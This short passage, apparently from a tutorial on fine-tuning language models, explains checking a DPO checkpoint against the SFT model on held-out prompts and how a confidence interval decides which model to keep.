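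The developer still needs to check whether DPO was worth doing. The halfway checkpoint's 61 per cent came from the prompts used to choose it, so the developer has people compare it with the SFT model on 400 of the 600 unused prompts. It wins 57 per cent of the time (±4.9 points), so the developer keeps it. If the interval had included 50 per cent, the SFT model would have been safer to release, however far the DPO loss had fallen.
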